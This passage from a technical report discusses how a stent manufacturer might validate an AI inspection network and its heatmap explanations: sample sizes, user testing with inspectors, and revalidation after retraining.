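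The 29 trials should use 29 different stents, since repeated photographs of one stent are not independent. They should also include the network's wrong rejections, where the inspector most needs help. If the network rejects 2% of stents and one rejection in ten is wrong, the manufacturer would have to inspect about 14,500 stents to collect 29 wrong rejections. It could instead create harmless reflections on purpose, much as it makes artificial defects, and report these cases separately.

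People can make explanations misleading on purpose, so anyone who receives one from an interested party needs independent checks.

**User testing.** Inspectors make mistakes with or without a map, so the test must measure whether the map reduces them. This requires a comparison group that sees only the score, and the formula for 29 or 299 trials does not apply. If inspectors overrule 60% of wrong rejections without the map and the manufacturer hopes for 70% with it, it needs about 350 decisions on wrong rejections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each inspector makes many of the decisions. The manufacturer must also record how often inspectors overrule correct rejections, which is the more dangerous mistake in this factory.

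Zanon Diaz and colleagues assume that a manufacturer will fully revalidate an inspection network after retraining it. Even when the network stays the same, they expect periodic reviews, checks for drift in the photographs, and revalidation after changes to the equipment or its settings. The manufacturer should also retest the heatmap on each of these occasions and after updating the explanation software. This would be very difficult for networks that keep learning while in use. Team-NB and IG-NB do not currently consider medical devices with such models certifiable unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep their operation within the validated scope.

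It is less clear whether the manufacturer has to repeat the user test each time. If the display is unchanged and the new maps pass the same technical tests, the manufacturer could argue that the earlier result still applies. But a retrained network makes different mistakes, and inspectors who learned to recognise the old ones may miss the new ones. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the user test with a smaller group, using only rejections that the new network got wrong.
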